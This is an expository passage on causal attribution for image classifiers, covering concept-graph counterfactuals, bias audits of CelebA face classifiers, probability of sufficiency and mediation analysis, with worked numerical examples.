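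The total effect also depends on how the concepts are related in the world. If so many old people dyed their hair that only 20% were grey, the total effect of age would fall to 0.52, even though the classifier had not changed. The CaCE would rise slightly, to 0.485.

### Counterfactuals on a concept graph

To find the total effect of age on a single portrait, we need to know what that person's hair would have looked like at a different age. Pearl's three steps of abduction, action and prediction apply here to the concepts as well as the image. Each concept has its own equation and noise. For hair, let the noise u be a random number between 0 and 1. A young person has grey hair if u is below 0.1, and an old person does if u is below 0.6.

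A young person without grey hair has a score of 0.1. In the abduction step, we infer from this person's age and hair that u is at least 0.1. The action step sets age to "old" and leaves u unchanged. In the prediction step, the hair turns grey if u is below 0.6, which has a probability of 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.556. The expected score is then 0.556 × 0.9 + 0.444 × 0.6 = 0.767. To produce a picture, an image generator redraws the face with the new concepts and the same image noise.

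The hair equation is an assumption, and others fit the labels equally well. If hair colour in old age were independent of hair colour in youth, the probability of grey hair would be 0.6 and the expected score 0.78. If, implausibly, everyone who was grey when young lost the grey when old, the probability would be 0.667 and the expected score 0.80. All three equations give an average total effect of 0.64. They differ only in what would happen to particular people, which cannot be determined from any collection of portraits.

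In *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution*, Álvaro Parafita and Jordi Vitrià avoided the choice by skipping abduction for the concepts that change. Many equations can produce the same distribution, and they wanted to avoid biasing the counterfactuals by choosing one arbitrarily. Their method represents each concept by a small neural network that takes the concept's causes and returns a probability distribution. After an intervention, it keeps every concept that the change can't affect and draws new values for the rest. But redrawing discards what the portrait shows about the person. In the invented example, a young person with grey hair would have a 40% chance of no longer having it when their age is changed to old.

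A concept graph also makes the editing harder, because one intervention may change several concepts at once. Parafita and Vitrià tried two existing face editors and found that the pictures got worse as they changed more concepts together. They tested their method instead on 3D Shapes, a set of 480,000 computer-made pictures. The set contains every combination of properties such as floor colour, wall colour and object shape, so they could look up each counterfactual picture.

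They sampled these pictures so that the class affected the floor colour. They then discarded pictures that were too dark or too bright, which made wall colour correlate with the class even though neither affected the other. For one misclassified picture, they tried every value of every property and averaged 100 samples for each. Only changing the floor colour corrected the prediction. This clearly explains one mistake, but they didn't measure how accurate such explanations are over many pictures, which the complete set would have allowed.

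### A face classifier that favoured pale skin

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2022) carried out all three steps on images of faces. The user supplies the concept graph, and the method estimates the equations from labelled pictures. An encoder infers the image noise. When a concept changes, the program updates that concept's direct effects, then their effects, and so on. A generator then draws the new picture.

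The first experiment used handwritten digits in which thicker strokes are also brighter. When the method changed the thickness, the brightness changed too, as the causal graph required. The method's errors were similar to those of DeepSCM, an earlier method, though somewhat larger for thickness and smaller for brightness.

They then examined a classifier trained to predict the label "attractive" in CelebA. They measured bias as the share of portraits whose predicted label an edit changes from "not attractive" to "attractive", minus the share it changes the other way. They compared each edited portrait with an unedited one that had passed through the same encoder and generator, so any detail the generator loses is missing from both. This improves on EncDec-CaCE, which compares a generated picture with a real photograph.

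| Edit | Predictions changed | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Black hair | 10.3% | 0.018 |
| Black hair and pale skin | 18.0% | 0.158 |
| Blond hair | 11.5% | −0.020 |
| Blond hair and pale skin | 15.5% | 0.073 |
| Brown hair | 9.9% | 0.041 |
| Brown hair and pale skin | 18.6% | 0.164 |
| Mirror image | 7.3% | −0.009 |

Dash and colleagues count a bias above 0.05 as significant, and only the edits with pale skin exceed it. None of these edits changes skin alone, so the effect of pale skin has to be estimated by comparing rows. Adding pale skin raises the bias by 0.14 with black hair, 0.12 with brown hair and 0.09 with blond hair. These differences are approximate because each row leaves out portraits that already had its features.

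The graph in this experiment has no arrows between concepts, so the results measure each concept's effect with the others held fixed. An appendix to the 2020 version of *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* adds a graph in which age affects grey hair, eyeglasses and a receding hairline. With this graph, making young people old gave a bias of −0.136, and making old people young gave 0.087. Dash and colleagues didn't repeat the test without the arrows, so it is unclear how much the hair, glasses and hairline contributed.

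To reduce the bias against darker skin, they trained the classifier further with a penalty:

loss = usual prediction error + λ × (score of unedited portrait − score of edited portrait)²

The scores are raw, before the classifier turns them into probabilities, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, the bias for black hair and pale skin fell from 0.159 to 0.032, and for brown hair and pale skin from 0.154 to 0.012. For blond hair it went from 0.077 to −0.041. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 82.6% to 82.3%.

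The same generator supplied the pictures for the penalty and for the final measurement. The classifier may therefore have learned to ignore the way this generator lightens skin, but may still respond to pale skin in photographs. Measuring the effect with a second generator would be a fairer test.

The bias measure can also miss changes to individual predictions because it is an average. Dash and colleagues offer a proof that a classifier with zero bias is counterfactually fair, meaning that changing the concept would not change anyone's prediction. That would follow if the bias were zero for each person, but it does not follow from an average of zero. If an edit switches the prediction to "attractive" for 10% of people and to "not attractive" for another 10%, the bias is zero even though a fifth of the predictions have changed. Dash and colleagues describe their method as a prototype that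 is unsuitable for deployment.

### Probability of sufficiency

Bjøru and colleagues, whose grey-hair results appeared earlier, set out the assumptions behind this kind of explanation more fully. Their framework has four parts:

- the concepts z, with a causal graph and an equation for each concept
- the residual factors w, meaning everything in the picture that the concepts don't determine, such as the background
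- a generator α, which produces the picture x = α(z, w)
- the classifier h, which produces the prediction ŷ = h(x)

The framework requires the residual factors w to be independent of the concepts z, because the method holds w fixed when it changes a concept. If a residual factor depended on that concept, it should change too.

They measure a concept's importance by its probability of sufficiency, a quantity that Pearl defined. For a concept C and a prediction that is either 0 or 1, it is

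PS = P(ŷ would be 1 under do(C = 1) | C = 0, ŷ = 0)

The probability of sufficiency is the probability that adding the concept would move a picture to class 1, given that the picture lacks the concept and the classifier puts it in class 0. CaCE averages changes in score over all pictures, whereas probability of sufficiency counts only changed decisions. A concept that raises every score by 0.2 has a probability of sufficiency of zero if no picture is within 0.2 of the threshold.

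When the concept has consequences for other concepts, the calculation for one portrait goes through every combination d of values that those other concepts could take:

PS = Σ P(consequences are d | intervention, this person's concepts) × [1 if the prediction changes in the picture with d, otherwise 0]

For example, the classifier labelled one woman "young". In the concept graph, age affects grey hair and glasses, so the generator drew four older versions of her, one for each combination of the two. The classifier still labelled her young in the version with neither, but labelled her old in the other three. Her probability of sufficiency is therefore the probability that she would have grey hair, glasses or both if she were old, which was 0.121. The probability of sufficiency was 0 when her hair and glasses were held fixed.

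For everyone the classifier had correctly labelled young, the figure was 0.972 with the graph and 0.966 without it. The result for this woman depended on the graph, but the graph barely changed the figure for the group because the other signs of age that the generator drew were enough to change nearly every prediction. The figure was 0.318 for grey hair alone, 0.002 for adding glasses and 0.000 for removing make-up. Grey hair seemed to matter more for people already wearing glasses (0.814 for men and 0.400 for women), but those groups had only 43 men and 15 women.

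The woman's figure of 0.121 is low because of the equation for grey hair. Grey hair has two causes in the model, age and gender, so each person's hair could follow any of 16 rules. Bjøru and colleagues gave five of them a probability above zero. Under these rules, 77.4% of people never go grey, 15.1% go grey only if they are old men, and 7.1% go grey whenever they are old. The other two rules cover 0.4%. So only 7.5% of old women have grey hair, which fits the celebrities in CelebA but not people in general. Bjøru and colleagues suggest changing these probabilities for anyone who wants explanations closer to ordinary expectations. The woman's probability of sufficiency would then rise, even though the classifier would be the same.

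### What makes a face "attractive" to the classifier

Bjøru and colleagues explained a second classifier, which predicts CelebA's "attractive" label. The table covers young people whom this classifier had labelled unattractive. It compares the probability that a change would reverse the prediction with the TCAV score for the same change.

| Change | Sufficiency, women | Sufficiency, men | TCAV, women | TCAV, men |
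|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove big nose | 0.574 | 0.147 | 0.745 | 0.714 |
| Add pointy nose | 0.350 | 0.306 | 0.660 | 0.646 |
| Add smile | 0.242 | 0.181 | 0.642 | 0.588 |
| Add bushy eyebrows | 0.177 | 0.109 | 0.182 | 0.292 |
| Add arched eyebrows | 0.034 | 0.003 | 0.995 | 0.977 |
| Remove arched eyebrows | 0.085 | 0.214 | 0.011 | 0.011 |

The two methods' results differ most for arched eyebrows. TCAV ranks adding them as the most helpful change, but adding them almost never reversed a prediction. This may be partly because TCAV counts every rise in the score, however small, but that wouldn't explain why removing arched eyebrows helped more often than adding them. Bjøru and colleagues suspect that the TCAV direction also captured other features that often accompany arched eyebrows, as happened with "car" and "bicycle" in the earlier example.

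The generator may also have affected the sufficiency figures. It treats "young" as all or nothing, so a person near the boundary comes out looking younger even when the label stays the same. If this pushes the portrait over the threshold, the effect is attributed to whichever concept the researchers changed. Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge the problem but compare edited portraits with the original photographs. Comparing them with regenerated, unedited portraits, as Dash and colleagues did, would remove much of this error. The error was probably not large in every case, since removing bushy eyebrows never changed anyone's classification to "attractive".

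Make-up is the only concept in this experiment whose effects on other concepts were traced. In the causal graph, make-up can make a nose look more pointed and eyebrows more arched. For young women without make-up whom the classifier had labelled unattractive, the probability that adding make-up would change the label to attractive (its probability of sufficiency) was 0.410. With the nose and eyebrows held fixed, it was 0.353.

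### When the equations are only partly known

Tian and Pearl (2013) point out in *Probabilities of Causation* that, even without confounding, probabilities of this kind depend on the equations and not just on how often things occur together. The data still limit the possible answers. In the invented example, the probability that a young person without grey hair would have it if old must lie between 0.556 and 0.667, whatever the equation. If we also assume that ageing never removes grey hair, the probability must be 0.556. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity and show that, together with the absence of confounding, it reduces the interval to a single value. Weaker knowledge can also help. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows the intervals by ruling out counterfactuals that conflict with the known part of the causal graph.

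Bjøru and colleagues computed such intervals by allowing every rule for each concept and every set of probabilities that fits the labels.

| Change | Chosen equations | All equations that fit | Other concepts fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One woman made old | 0.121 | 0.121 to 0.138 | 0.000 |
| All people correctly labelled young made old | 0.972 | 0.970 to 0.973 | 0.966 |
| Young women given make-up | 0.410 | 0.401 to 0.442 | 0.353 |

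In all three cases, holding the other concepts fixed gives a result outside the interval, so no choice of equations on this graph could produce it. Redrawing the woman's hair and glasses, as Parafita and Vitrià would, gives 0.137, which is near the opposite end of her interval from the result of the chosen equations.

These intervals are narrow, but Bjøru and colleagues warn that for rare combinations of concepts an interval can run from 0 to 1. Two sets of equations could then fit the same data and give opposite explanations, each with complete certainty. The intervals also cover only uncertainty about the equations, not errors in the graph or in the images the generator draws, so an interval of 0.970 to 0.973 is not the total margin of error.

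### Who decides which way the arrows point?

Bjøru and colleagues used a language model to choose most of the arrow directions in their causal graph. The model served as the expert in a method from *Expert-In-The-Loop Causal Discovery* (Ankan and Textor, 2025). In this method, statistical tests find pairs of concepts whose association the current graph doesn't explain, and the expert chooses the direction of the arrow added between them. In simulations, the method did better than learning the graph from data alone when the expert was right at least two-thirds of the time.

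Language models have a mixed record at identifying direct causes. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) asked 12 open-weight models whether one variable directly causes another, using six published causal graphs. The models wrongly answered yes 36.0% of the time when the causation ran the other way, and 40.0% of the time when the cause acted only through other variables. In more than 80% of each kind of error, they gave a confidence of at least 80%.

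The 36.0% isn't directly comparable with the one-in-three limit in the simulations. Kumar and colleagues asked about each direction separately, so the answer could be yes for both, whereas Ankan and Textor need only a choice between two directions. Faces are also an easier subject, since few human or AI experts would claim that grey hair causes old age, while several of the six graphs concern harder, technical subjects such as coal gasifiers.

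*Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) notes that whether an effect is direct depends on which other variables the graph includes, which the question "does X cause Y?" doesn't specify. This is partly why direct and indirect causes get confused. The confusion can still distort an explanation. An unnecessary arrow from age to a concept doesn't necessarily change the total effect if the equations are otherwise right, but a reversed arrow can, as the 0.589 for grey hair showed.

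Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents*, argue that language models should not supply any arrows, because nobody can then tell whether an arrow reflects the data, reflects a common belief in the training text, or was made up. This is a good reason to record where each arrow came from. But data often don't determine an arrow's direction, so someone has to supply it, and Zheng and colleagues accept constraints that a user or domain expert has explicitly approved. A CelebA graph has few enough arrows for a person to check every one.

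The harder cases in these graphs are those where neither direction of an arrow is right. Make-up and a pointed nose, like gender and smiling, may be correlated only because of how the photographs were chosen or how people labelled them. An expert who has to pick a direction can't say this. If the arrows from make-up to the nose and to the eyebrows are both wrong, the effect of make-up is 0.353, not 0.410.

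Bjøru and colleagues also ruled out some links between concepts by hand. Treating age and gender as independent probably does little harm to the results for age, because each calculation keeps the person's actual gender. It matters more for the effect of gender, since with an arrow from gender to age, changing someone's gender would also change their age. They also ruled out a direct link between smiling and a big nose, which is more doubtful because a smile widens the nose slightly, and a total effect of smiling should include that.

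### Residual factors that contain the whole image

The weakest part of the implementation is its treatment of w. The framework assumes that w, the list of residual factors, is independent of the concepts z. Bjøru and colleagues used StarGAN, which takes the original photograph x and the new concept values as input, so in effect they set w equal to x. This violates the assumption because the photograph contains all the original concepts.

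Bjøru and colleagues assume instead that StarGAN overwrites every trace of the old values, and they checked this by looking at the results. If some traces remain, the estimated effects will probably be too small, as when an autoencoder redraws a dog that it should have removed. They acknowledge that the generator might also change too much because, like the generators discussed earlier, it can learn the correlations in CelebA.

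The choice of concepts adds to the problem. The graph includes only the few CelebA labels that correlated most with each class, and the rest of the 40 are treated as residual factors, independent of the chosen ones. Baldness is a CelebA label that clearly isn't independent of age, but it isn't among the concepts that age changes in the graph. When an edit makes men older, the generator either makes some of them bald, an effect missing from the graph, or leaves out part of the total effect of age. Measuring how often the unused labels change after an edit would show which happens.

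### Choosing between the two effects

Bjøru and colleagues prefer the total effect because it doesn't depend on which concepts someone has labelled. The direct effect, measured with the other labelled concepts held fixed, can change with the labels even when the classifier stays the same. If age is the only labelled concept, there are no others to hold fixed, so its direct effect equals its total effect. Once grey hair and glasses are also labelled, holding them fixed removes the part of age's effect that passes through them. If every visible sign of age were labelled, holding them all fixed would leave nothing in the picture for age to change, and its direct effect would be zero.

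This argument is strong for broad concepts such as age, which consist largely of their visible consequences. Dash and colleagues make a similar point about medical scans. Age affects the relative size of organs, so a scan of an older patient with a young patient's organs would be unrealistic. The total effect is the right one for predicting how a classifier will treat people as they change, for example whether a system that estimates age from passport photographs will still work for the same customers in 20 years. Those predictions need a correct graph and equations that fit the people in question rather than a collection of celebrities.

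A developer who wants to repair a classifier usually needs the effect of a concept with other concepts fixed. A total effect of 0.64 for age doesn't show whether the network responds to hair or to wrinkles, so the developer can't tell whether adding young people with grey hair to the training pictures would help. Mediation analysis goes further and divides the 0.64 into a direct part and a part that passes through the hair. Deletion methods such as the one by Russo and colleagues also leave the other concepts unchanged, which suits this purpose. For concepts that change no others, such as grey hair in the invented example, the total effect equals the effect with other concepts fixed.

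For a fairness audit, the choice is partly moral. If a classifier gives old people lower scores only because of their grey hair, age has no effect when hair colour is held fixed, but its total effect is still negative. An auditor who thinks that penalising grey hair is a way of penalising age should report the total effect. One who thinks the classifier can legitimately use hair colour, perhaps because its task is to recognise hair dye, has reason to hold hair colour fixed.

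## How does mediation analysis separate direct from indirect effects?

In the invented face example, age raises the average "old" score by 0.64 if hair turns grey with age, but by only 0.465 if everyone keeps the hair they have. The direct effect of age depends on which hair people keep, because age raises the score by 0.5 for people whose hair isn't grey and by 0.4 for people whose hair is. The difference of 0.175 between the two averages is therefore not a unique measure of the effect that runs through hair. Mediation analysis defines the different possible direct and indirect effects and the conditions under which researchers can estimate them.

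The definitions need some notation. Y(a, m) is the score a portrait would get if the person's age were a and their hair colour were m. M(a) is the hair colour that this person would have at age a. If someone becomes old and their hair changes accordingly, the score is Y(old, M(old)), so the total effect is

TE = E[Y(old, M(old))] − E[Y(young, M(young))]

### Controlled and natural effects

A controlled direct effect is the effect of age when everyone has the same hair colour m:

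CDE(m) = E[Y(old, m)] − E[Y(young, m)]

The controlled direct effect of age is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 for hair that isn't grey and 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 for grey hair. These numbers are useful to someone who plans to control the mediator. For example, if they recoloured all hair brown before classifying the portraits, age would still raise the score by 0.5. The CaCE of age is the average of the two controlled direct effects, weighted by the share of portraits with each hair colour.

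For the natural direct effect, each person becomes old but keeps the hair they would have had when young:

NDE = E[Y(old, M(young))] − E[Y(young, M(young))]

Of the young people, 90% don't have grey hair and 10% do, so the natural direct effect is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.49.

For the natural indirect effect, the face stays young and only the hair changes, to the colour it would have in old age:

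NIE = E[Y(young, M(old))] − E[Y(young, M(young))]

Grey hair raises the score of a young face by 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, and ageing raises the share of people with grey hair by 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. The natural indirect effect is therefore 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20.

James Robins and Sander Greenland defined the natural direct effect in 1992 as the "pure direct effect", according to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015). It formalises questions such as how much of the effect of giving up smoking on heart attacks does not run through high blood pressure. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gave it its current name. In Pearl's example of how it differs from a controlled direct effect, a patient takes aspirin only when taking a certain drug, and the drug helps this patient only in combination with aspirin. The drug has no natural direct effect on this patient,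 because without the drug the patient takes no aspirin. But it does have a controlled direct effect if a doctor makes sure that the patient takes aspirin with or without the drug.

Natural effects help predict what would happen if someone blocked one route and left the other open. In another of Pearl's examples, a drug causes headaches, which lead patients to take aspirin, and the manufacturer wants to know whether the drug would still work without this side effect. The equivalent for faces is a dye that reverses only the greying caused by age. If everyone used it, age would raise the score by 0.49. The indirect effect is what would remain if a filter made every face look young but left the hair unchanged. Old people would then score 0.34 on average and young people 0.14.

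There is no controlled indirect effect, because isolating it would require blocking the direct route. Fixing the hair blocks the route through the hair, but the direct route has no variable to fix.

### Why don't the two parts add up to the total?

The natural direct and indirect effects add up to 0.69, which is 0.05 more than the total effect. The difference comes from an interaction between age and hair. Grey hair adds 0.4 to the score of a young face but only 0.3 to that of an old one, so someone who gets both signs of age gains less than the sum of the two separate gains. *Relationship between mediation analysis and the structured life course approach* gives a formula for this "mediated interaction". With the scores from the example, it is

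(0.9 − 0.6 − 0.5 + 0.1) × (0.6 − 0.1) = −0.1 × 0.5 = −0.05

The first bracket is the difference between grey hair's effect on an old face and its effect on a young one. The second is the increase in the share of people with grey hair.

*Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes a finer division by the statistician Tyler VanderWeele, which also splits the natural direct effect. The natural direct effect of 0.49 is the controlled effect of 0.5 minus 0.01, because 10% of young people already have grey hair and age adds 0.1 less to their scores. The total effect is 0.5 − 0.01 + 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.64.

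Pearl proves that the total effect always equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change:

TE = NDE(young → old) − NIE(old → young)

In the reverse change, the face stays old while the hair returns to its youthful colour. The share of people with grey hair falls by 0.5, and losing grey hair lowers an old face's score by 0.3, so the reverse indirect effect is −0.15. The total effect is the direct effect minus the reverse indirect effect, or 0.49 − (−0.15) = 0.64.

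This gives two ways to divide the total effect exactly, which differ in whether the hair or the rest of the face changes first. *Causal Mediation Analysis with a Three-Dimensional Image Mediator* (Chen and Zhou, 2023) presents both.

| Order of changes | Direct part | Indirect part | Total | Share through hair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face ages first, then hair | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 23% |
| Hair changes first, then face | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 31% |

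Neither order is more correct, so a single percentage for "the part due to hair" depends on an unstated choice. Subtracting the CaCE gives 0.175, halfway between 0.15 and 0.20, because half the people in the portraits are old. The choice would not matter if grey hair had the same effect at every age.

An interaction can also account for the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example of a drug that activates a protein and then works with it to attack a disease. Neither the drug nor the activated protein does anything alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the treatment works. The same would be true of a classifier that labelled a face old only if it had both wrinkles and grey hair, provided no young person had either.

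### Four assumptions about the portraits

Researchers who have labelled portraits but no way of editing them can use two formulas that Pearl derives for the simplest case:

NDE = Σₘ [E(Y | old, m) − E(Y | young, m)] × P(m | young)

NIE = Σₘ E(Y | young, m) × [P(m | old) − P(m | young)]

These are the calculations that gave 0.49 and 0.20. With real portraits, they give the natural effects only under four assumptions.

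The formula is correct only if nothing unmeasured affects both the concept and the output. Suppose one of the magazines that supplied the portraits mostly photographs old people and uses harsh lighting, and the classifier treats harsh lighting as a sign of age. The formula would then count the effect of the lighting as part of the direct effect of age.

Mediation analysis assumes that no unmeasured variable affects both the concept and the mediator. If the portraits show politicians and actors, the politicians may be older and less likely to dye their hair. Some of the difference in grey hair between old and young people would then be due to their profession, and the estimated indirect effect would be too large.

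The formula is valid only if nothing unmeasured affects both the mediator and the output. For example, people who dye their hair may also wear make-up that hides their wrinkles. Among people of the same age, those with grey hair would then have more visible wrinkles, so the formula would attribute the effect of the wrinkles to the hair.

Finally, the concept must not change anything that affects both the mediator and the output. This assumption would fail if people took up make-up and hair dye as they got older. Make-up would then confound hair and score, but it would also be one of the ways age affects the score.

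If lighting, profession or make-up causes one of the first three problems, researchers can solve it by labelling that variable and comparing portraits that share the same value of it. Labels alone don't solve the fourth, because ignoring make-up leaves the effect of hair confounded, while holding make-up fixed removes part of the effect of age. Y(old, M(young)) is the score for a face with the make-up the person would wear when old and hair that depends on their habits when young. To average this score, researchers would need to know how often people who dye their hair when young would wear make-up when old, which they can't learn from a collection with one portrait per person. *Do early life cognitive ability and self-regulation skills explain socio-economic inequalities* calls this problem "intermediate confounding" and lists it among the difficulties of estimating natural effects.

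Chen and Zhou combine the four assumptions into two independence conditions, known as sequential ignorability. They also require every value of the mediator to be possible under each value of the cause. In the face example, the collection must therefore include young people with grey hair.

### Why randomising age isn't enough

If a coin toss decided each person's age, the first two problems would disappear, because age would no longer depend on the person's profession or on which magazine took the picture. But hair colour would not be assigned at random, so it could still be associated with make-up within each age group.

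Suppose a coin toss decides age and the classifier ignores hair. Half the people wear make-up and dye their hair, so their hair is never grey. Of the others, half have grey hair when young and all have it when old. The classifier gives young faces a score of 0.1 with make-up and 0.4 without.

Among 400 young people, the 100 with grey hair have an average score of 0.4. Of the other 300, the 200 with make-up average 0.1 and the 100 without it average 0.4, so the group's average is (200 × 0.1 + 100 × 0.4) / 300 = 0.2. Grey hair occurs in 25% of the young and 50% of the old. The formula therefore gives an indirect effect of (0.4 − 0.2) × (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.05, although the true effect is zero.

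Assigning hair colour with a second coin would break its link to make-up and let researchers measure the controlled effects. They would still need a further assumption to calculate the natural direct effect. They would know the average effect of age for each hair colour and, from the one-coin experiment, how common grey hair is among young people. Weighting the effects by how common each hair colour is assumes that people who would naturally have grey hair when young respond to age in the same way as people assigned grey hair by the coin.

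### Two worlds that never occur together

This extra assumption is necessary because Y(old, M(young)) combines two situations that can't both occur. The person is old, but has the hair they would have had if they were young. As Pearl reports, Robins and Greenland pointed out that measuring such a quantity would require testing the same people twice, with and without the treatment. This is rarely possible, because a patient who has had the treatment can't become untreated again.

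Pearl solves this by assuming that the noise terms in the equations for age, hair and score are independent of one another. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* describes the resulting conditions as stronger than Robins's. Pearl's conditions relate what would happen to a person at one age to what would happen to the same person at another, so no ordinary experiment could disprove them. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) argues that a natural direct effect is empirically meaningful only if it is clear how someone could carry out the interventions.

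Interventional effects avoid the problem by replacing each person's own counterfactual hair with a random draw. Let H(a) be a hair colour drawn from those that similar people would have at age a. One way to define the effects is

interventional direct effect = E[Y(old, H(young))] − E[Y(young, H(young))]

interventional indirect effect = E[Y(old, H(old))] − E[Y(old, H(young))]

In the face example, these are 0.49 and 0.15, the same as in the first row of the table. An experimenter could in principle measure them by assigning everyone an age and then drawing their hair colour at random. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* notes that data can identify interventional effects even if the cause changes a confounder of the mediator and the outcome. In the make-up example, researchers would still need to label the make-up.

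The disadvantage is that a random draw ignores how a person's hair colour is related to their other traits. Suppose half the people go grey with age but always wear a hat, so their hair never affects the score. The other half never go grey and never wear a hat, although grey hair would raise their scores by 0.4. Age changes nobody's score through their hair, so the natural indirect effect is zero. But if hair colours are drawn at random from all old people, half of those without hats will get grey hair, which gives an interventional indirect effect of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.10. Drawing separately for people with and without hats would correct this, but it requires hat labels. An interventional effect therefore describes what would happen if the distribution of hair colours changed, which may differ from how age affects each person's score through their hair.

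### Several mediators

Age also makes people more likely to wear glasses, and an auditor may want a separate estimate of the effect through each mediator. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues, 2014) calls this a much more ambitious task than treating all the mediators as one block. Its example is the effect of heavy drinking on blood pressure, which may run through body weight, a liver enzyme and other routes. Pearl shows that the natural effect along a single route can be impossible to identify even without unmeasured confounding. This happens, for example, when age changes make-up habits, which affect both hair colour and, directly, the score. Isolating the route through hair colour would require each person to have two different sets of make-up habits at once.

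Vansteelandt and Daniel extended interventional effects to several mediators in 2017. *Childhood adversity and gestational diabetes* applies this kind of analysis to two mediators, body mass index and depression, dividing the total effect into a direct effect, an indirect effect through each mediator, and a remainder that arises when the mediators depend on each other. According to *Mediation Analyses of the Mechanisms by Which Socioeconomic Status, Comorbidity, Stroke Severity*, a practical advantage of interventional effects is that they don't require strong assumptions about which mediator causes which. That would be useful for portraits, where the causal direction between concepts is often in doubt.

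To see where the remainder comes from, suppose no young person has grey hair or glasses, while half of old people have both and the other half have neither. The classifier adds 0.4 to the score of an old face only if it has both. Together, the two mediators therefore raise the average by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. *Heterogeneous Mediation Analysis for Cox Proportional Hazards Model With Multiple Mediators* distinguishes between drawing each mediator separately and drawing them jointly, and here the difference matters:

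- Giving old faces the hair of old people but the glasses of young people changes nothing, because nobody has glasses. The effect through hair is 0.
- Also giving them the glasses of old people, in a separate draw, produces both features in a quarter of the faces. The effect through glasses is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10.
- Drawing hair and glasses jointly produces both features in half the faces. This adds the remaining 0.10.

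If glasses had come first, the results for hair and glasses would have been swapped. The order of calculation can therefore determine which concept appears to matter, even when researchers assume nothing about which one causes the other.

### CHIME's mediation analysis

Biswas included a mediation analysis in CHIME, which estimates effects from crowd workers' labels. The cause is an object, such as a butter knife, and the mediator is a colour or shape. In CHIME's linear equations, the direct effect is the object's coefficient, a. The indirect effect is c × b, where c is the object's effect on the mediator and b is the mediator's effect on the prediction. Biswas reports the mediation proportion, the indirect effect divided by the sum of the two effects. In the face example this would be 0.20 / 0.69 = 29%.

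The thesis presents the results as colour maps, without a number for each pair of concepts. The upper ends of the colour scales roughly indicate the largest proportions.

| Network | Predicted class | Upper end of scale | Pairs that Biswas highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | Dinner cutlery | 0.05 | Teaspoon through teaspoon shape |
| SqueezeNet | Dinner cutlery | 0.25 | Butter knife through bronze, knife through a rounded rectangle |
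| Inception V3 | Mantis | 0.25 | Mantis through mantis shape |
| SqueezeNet | Mantis | 0.30 | Fingers through skin colour, ant statue and pruner through silver |

If the results are taken at face value, colours and shapes mediate only a small part of the objects' effects. This is surprising for the first network, where bronze had the largest estimated effect on the cutlery class but isn't among the mediators on the map. The conference version states that bronze mediates most of the butter knife's effect in the same network. Its map shows only colours, so the two analyses may have used different sets of concepts, but neither version explains the difference.

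The analysis also depends on assumptions about confounding, one of which the planted bias violates. The bronze cutlery mostly lay on a black background, but CHIME's template adjusts only for the object when estimating the effect of a colour. If the network responded to the black background, the regression could attribute that response to bronze. Recolouring the cutlery on the same background would show whether the colour or the background mattered.

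Some of the effects are hard to interpret even without confounding. Measuring the direct effect of a mantis, with its shape held fixed, would require pictures of a mantis that isn't shaped like one. Biswas also describes the indirect effect in words as the effect of the object when the mediator is present. Taken literally, that is a controlled direct effect, which would be 0.4 in the face example, not 0.20.

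To support the results, Biswas points out that fingers, ant statues and pruners appear in pictures that the network confidently classifies as "mantis". This confirms that the concepts occur together with the prediction, but not that they affect it or that their colours mediate the effect.

### Scoring a picture that could never be taken

With an image classifier, researchers can avoid the obstacle that Robins and Greenland described. They can run the classifier on the same face repeatedly, and one run doesn't affect the next. If they have a faithful generator, they can also edit a picture of a young person to make the face old and leave the hair unchanged. By scoring that picture, researchers can measure Y(old, M(young)) directly, which epidemiologists can only infer.

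Take a young person without grey hair, whose portrait scores 0.1. The analysis needs three edited versions:

- Ageing everything except the hair gives a score of 0.6, so the direct effect is 0.5. This requires no equation for hair colour, because the photograph already shows the person's hair when young.
- Changing only the hair does require such an equation. With the one used earlier, this person would have grey hair in old age with a probability of 0.556. The expected score is 0.556 × 0.5 + 0.444 × 0.1 = 0.322, so the indirect effect is 0.222.
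- Changing both gives an expected score of 0.767 and a total effect of 0.667.

The interaction is 0.667 − 0.5 − 0.222, or about −0.056. The first edit gives an average direct effect of 0.49 over all the young people. Making the old people's faces young while keeping their hair lowers their scores by 0.44 on average. Researchers can therefore measure the direct part of each exact division without knowing how hair changes with age.

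Editing also avoids confounding of the output. If the lighting, make-up and everything else stay the same when the hair turns grey, only the hair can change the score. In the example where the classifier ignored hair, recolouring the hair would correctly show no effect, whereas the formula gave 0.05. Make-up that changes with age also no longer prevents us from producing the picture, because the generator can combine old-age make-up with young hair, though someone still has to specify what make-up the person would wear when old.

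The largest remaining assumption is about how age affects hair. The classifier's scores don't show how often people go grey, so this has to come from the labels or from outside knowledge. If politicians in the collection are both older and less likely to dye their hair, the estimated indirect effect will still be too large, however good the generator is. If grey hair has the largest effect on the scores of the people most likely to get it, applying the same probability to everyone will underestimate the indirect effect.

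Measuring direct and indirect effects also requires a more accurate generator than measuring a total effect. Rasal and colleagues write that image generators still have difficulty preserving a person's identity and making only the intended causal changes. Mediation analysis is harder still because it relies on young faces with grey hair and old faces without it, and young faces with grey hair, at least, are rare in most collections. If an edit meant to age only the face also turned the hair of 10% of the dark-haired people grey, the measured direct effect of age would rise from 0.49 to 0.517 because it would include part of the effect of hair.

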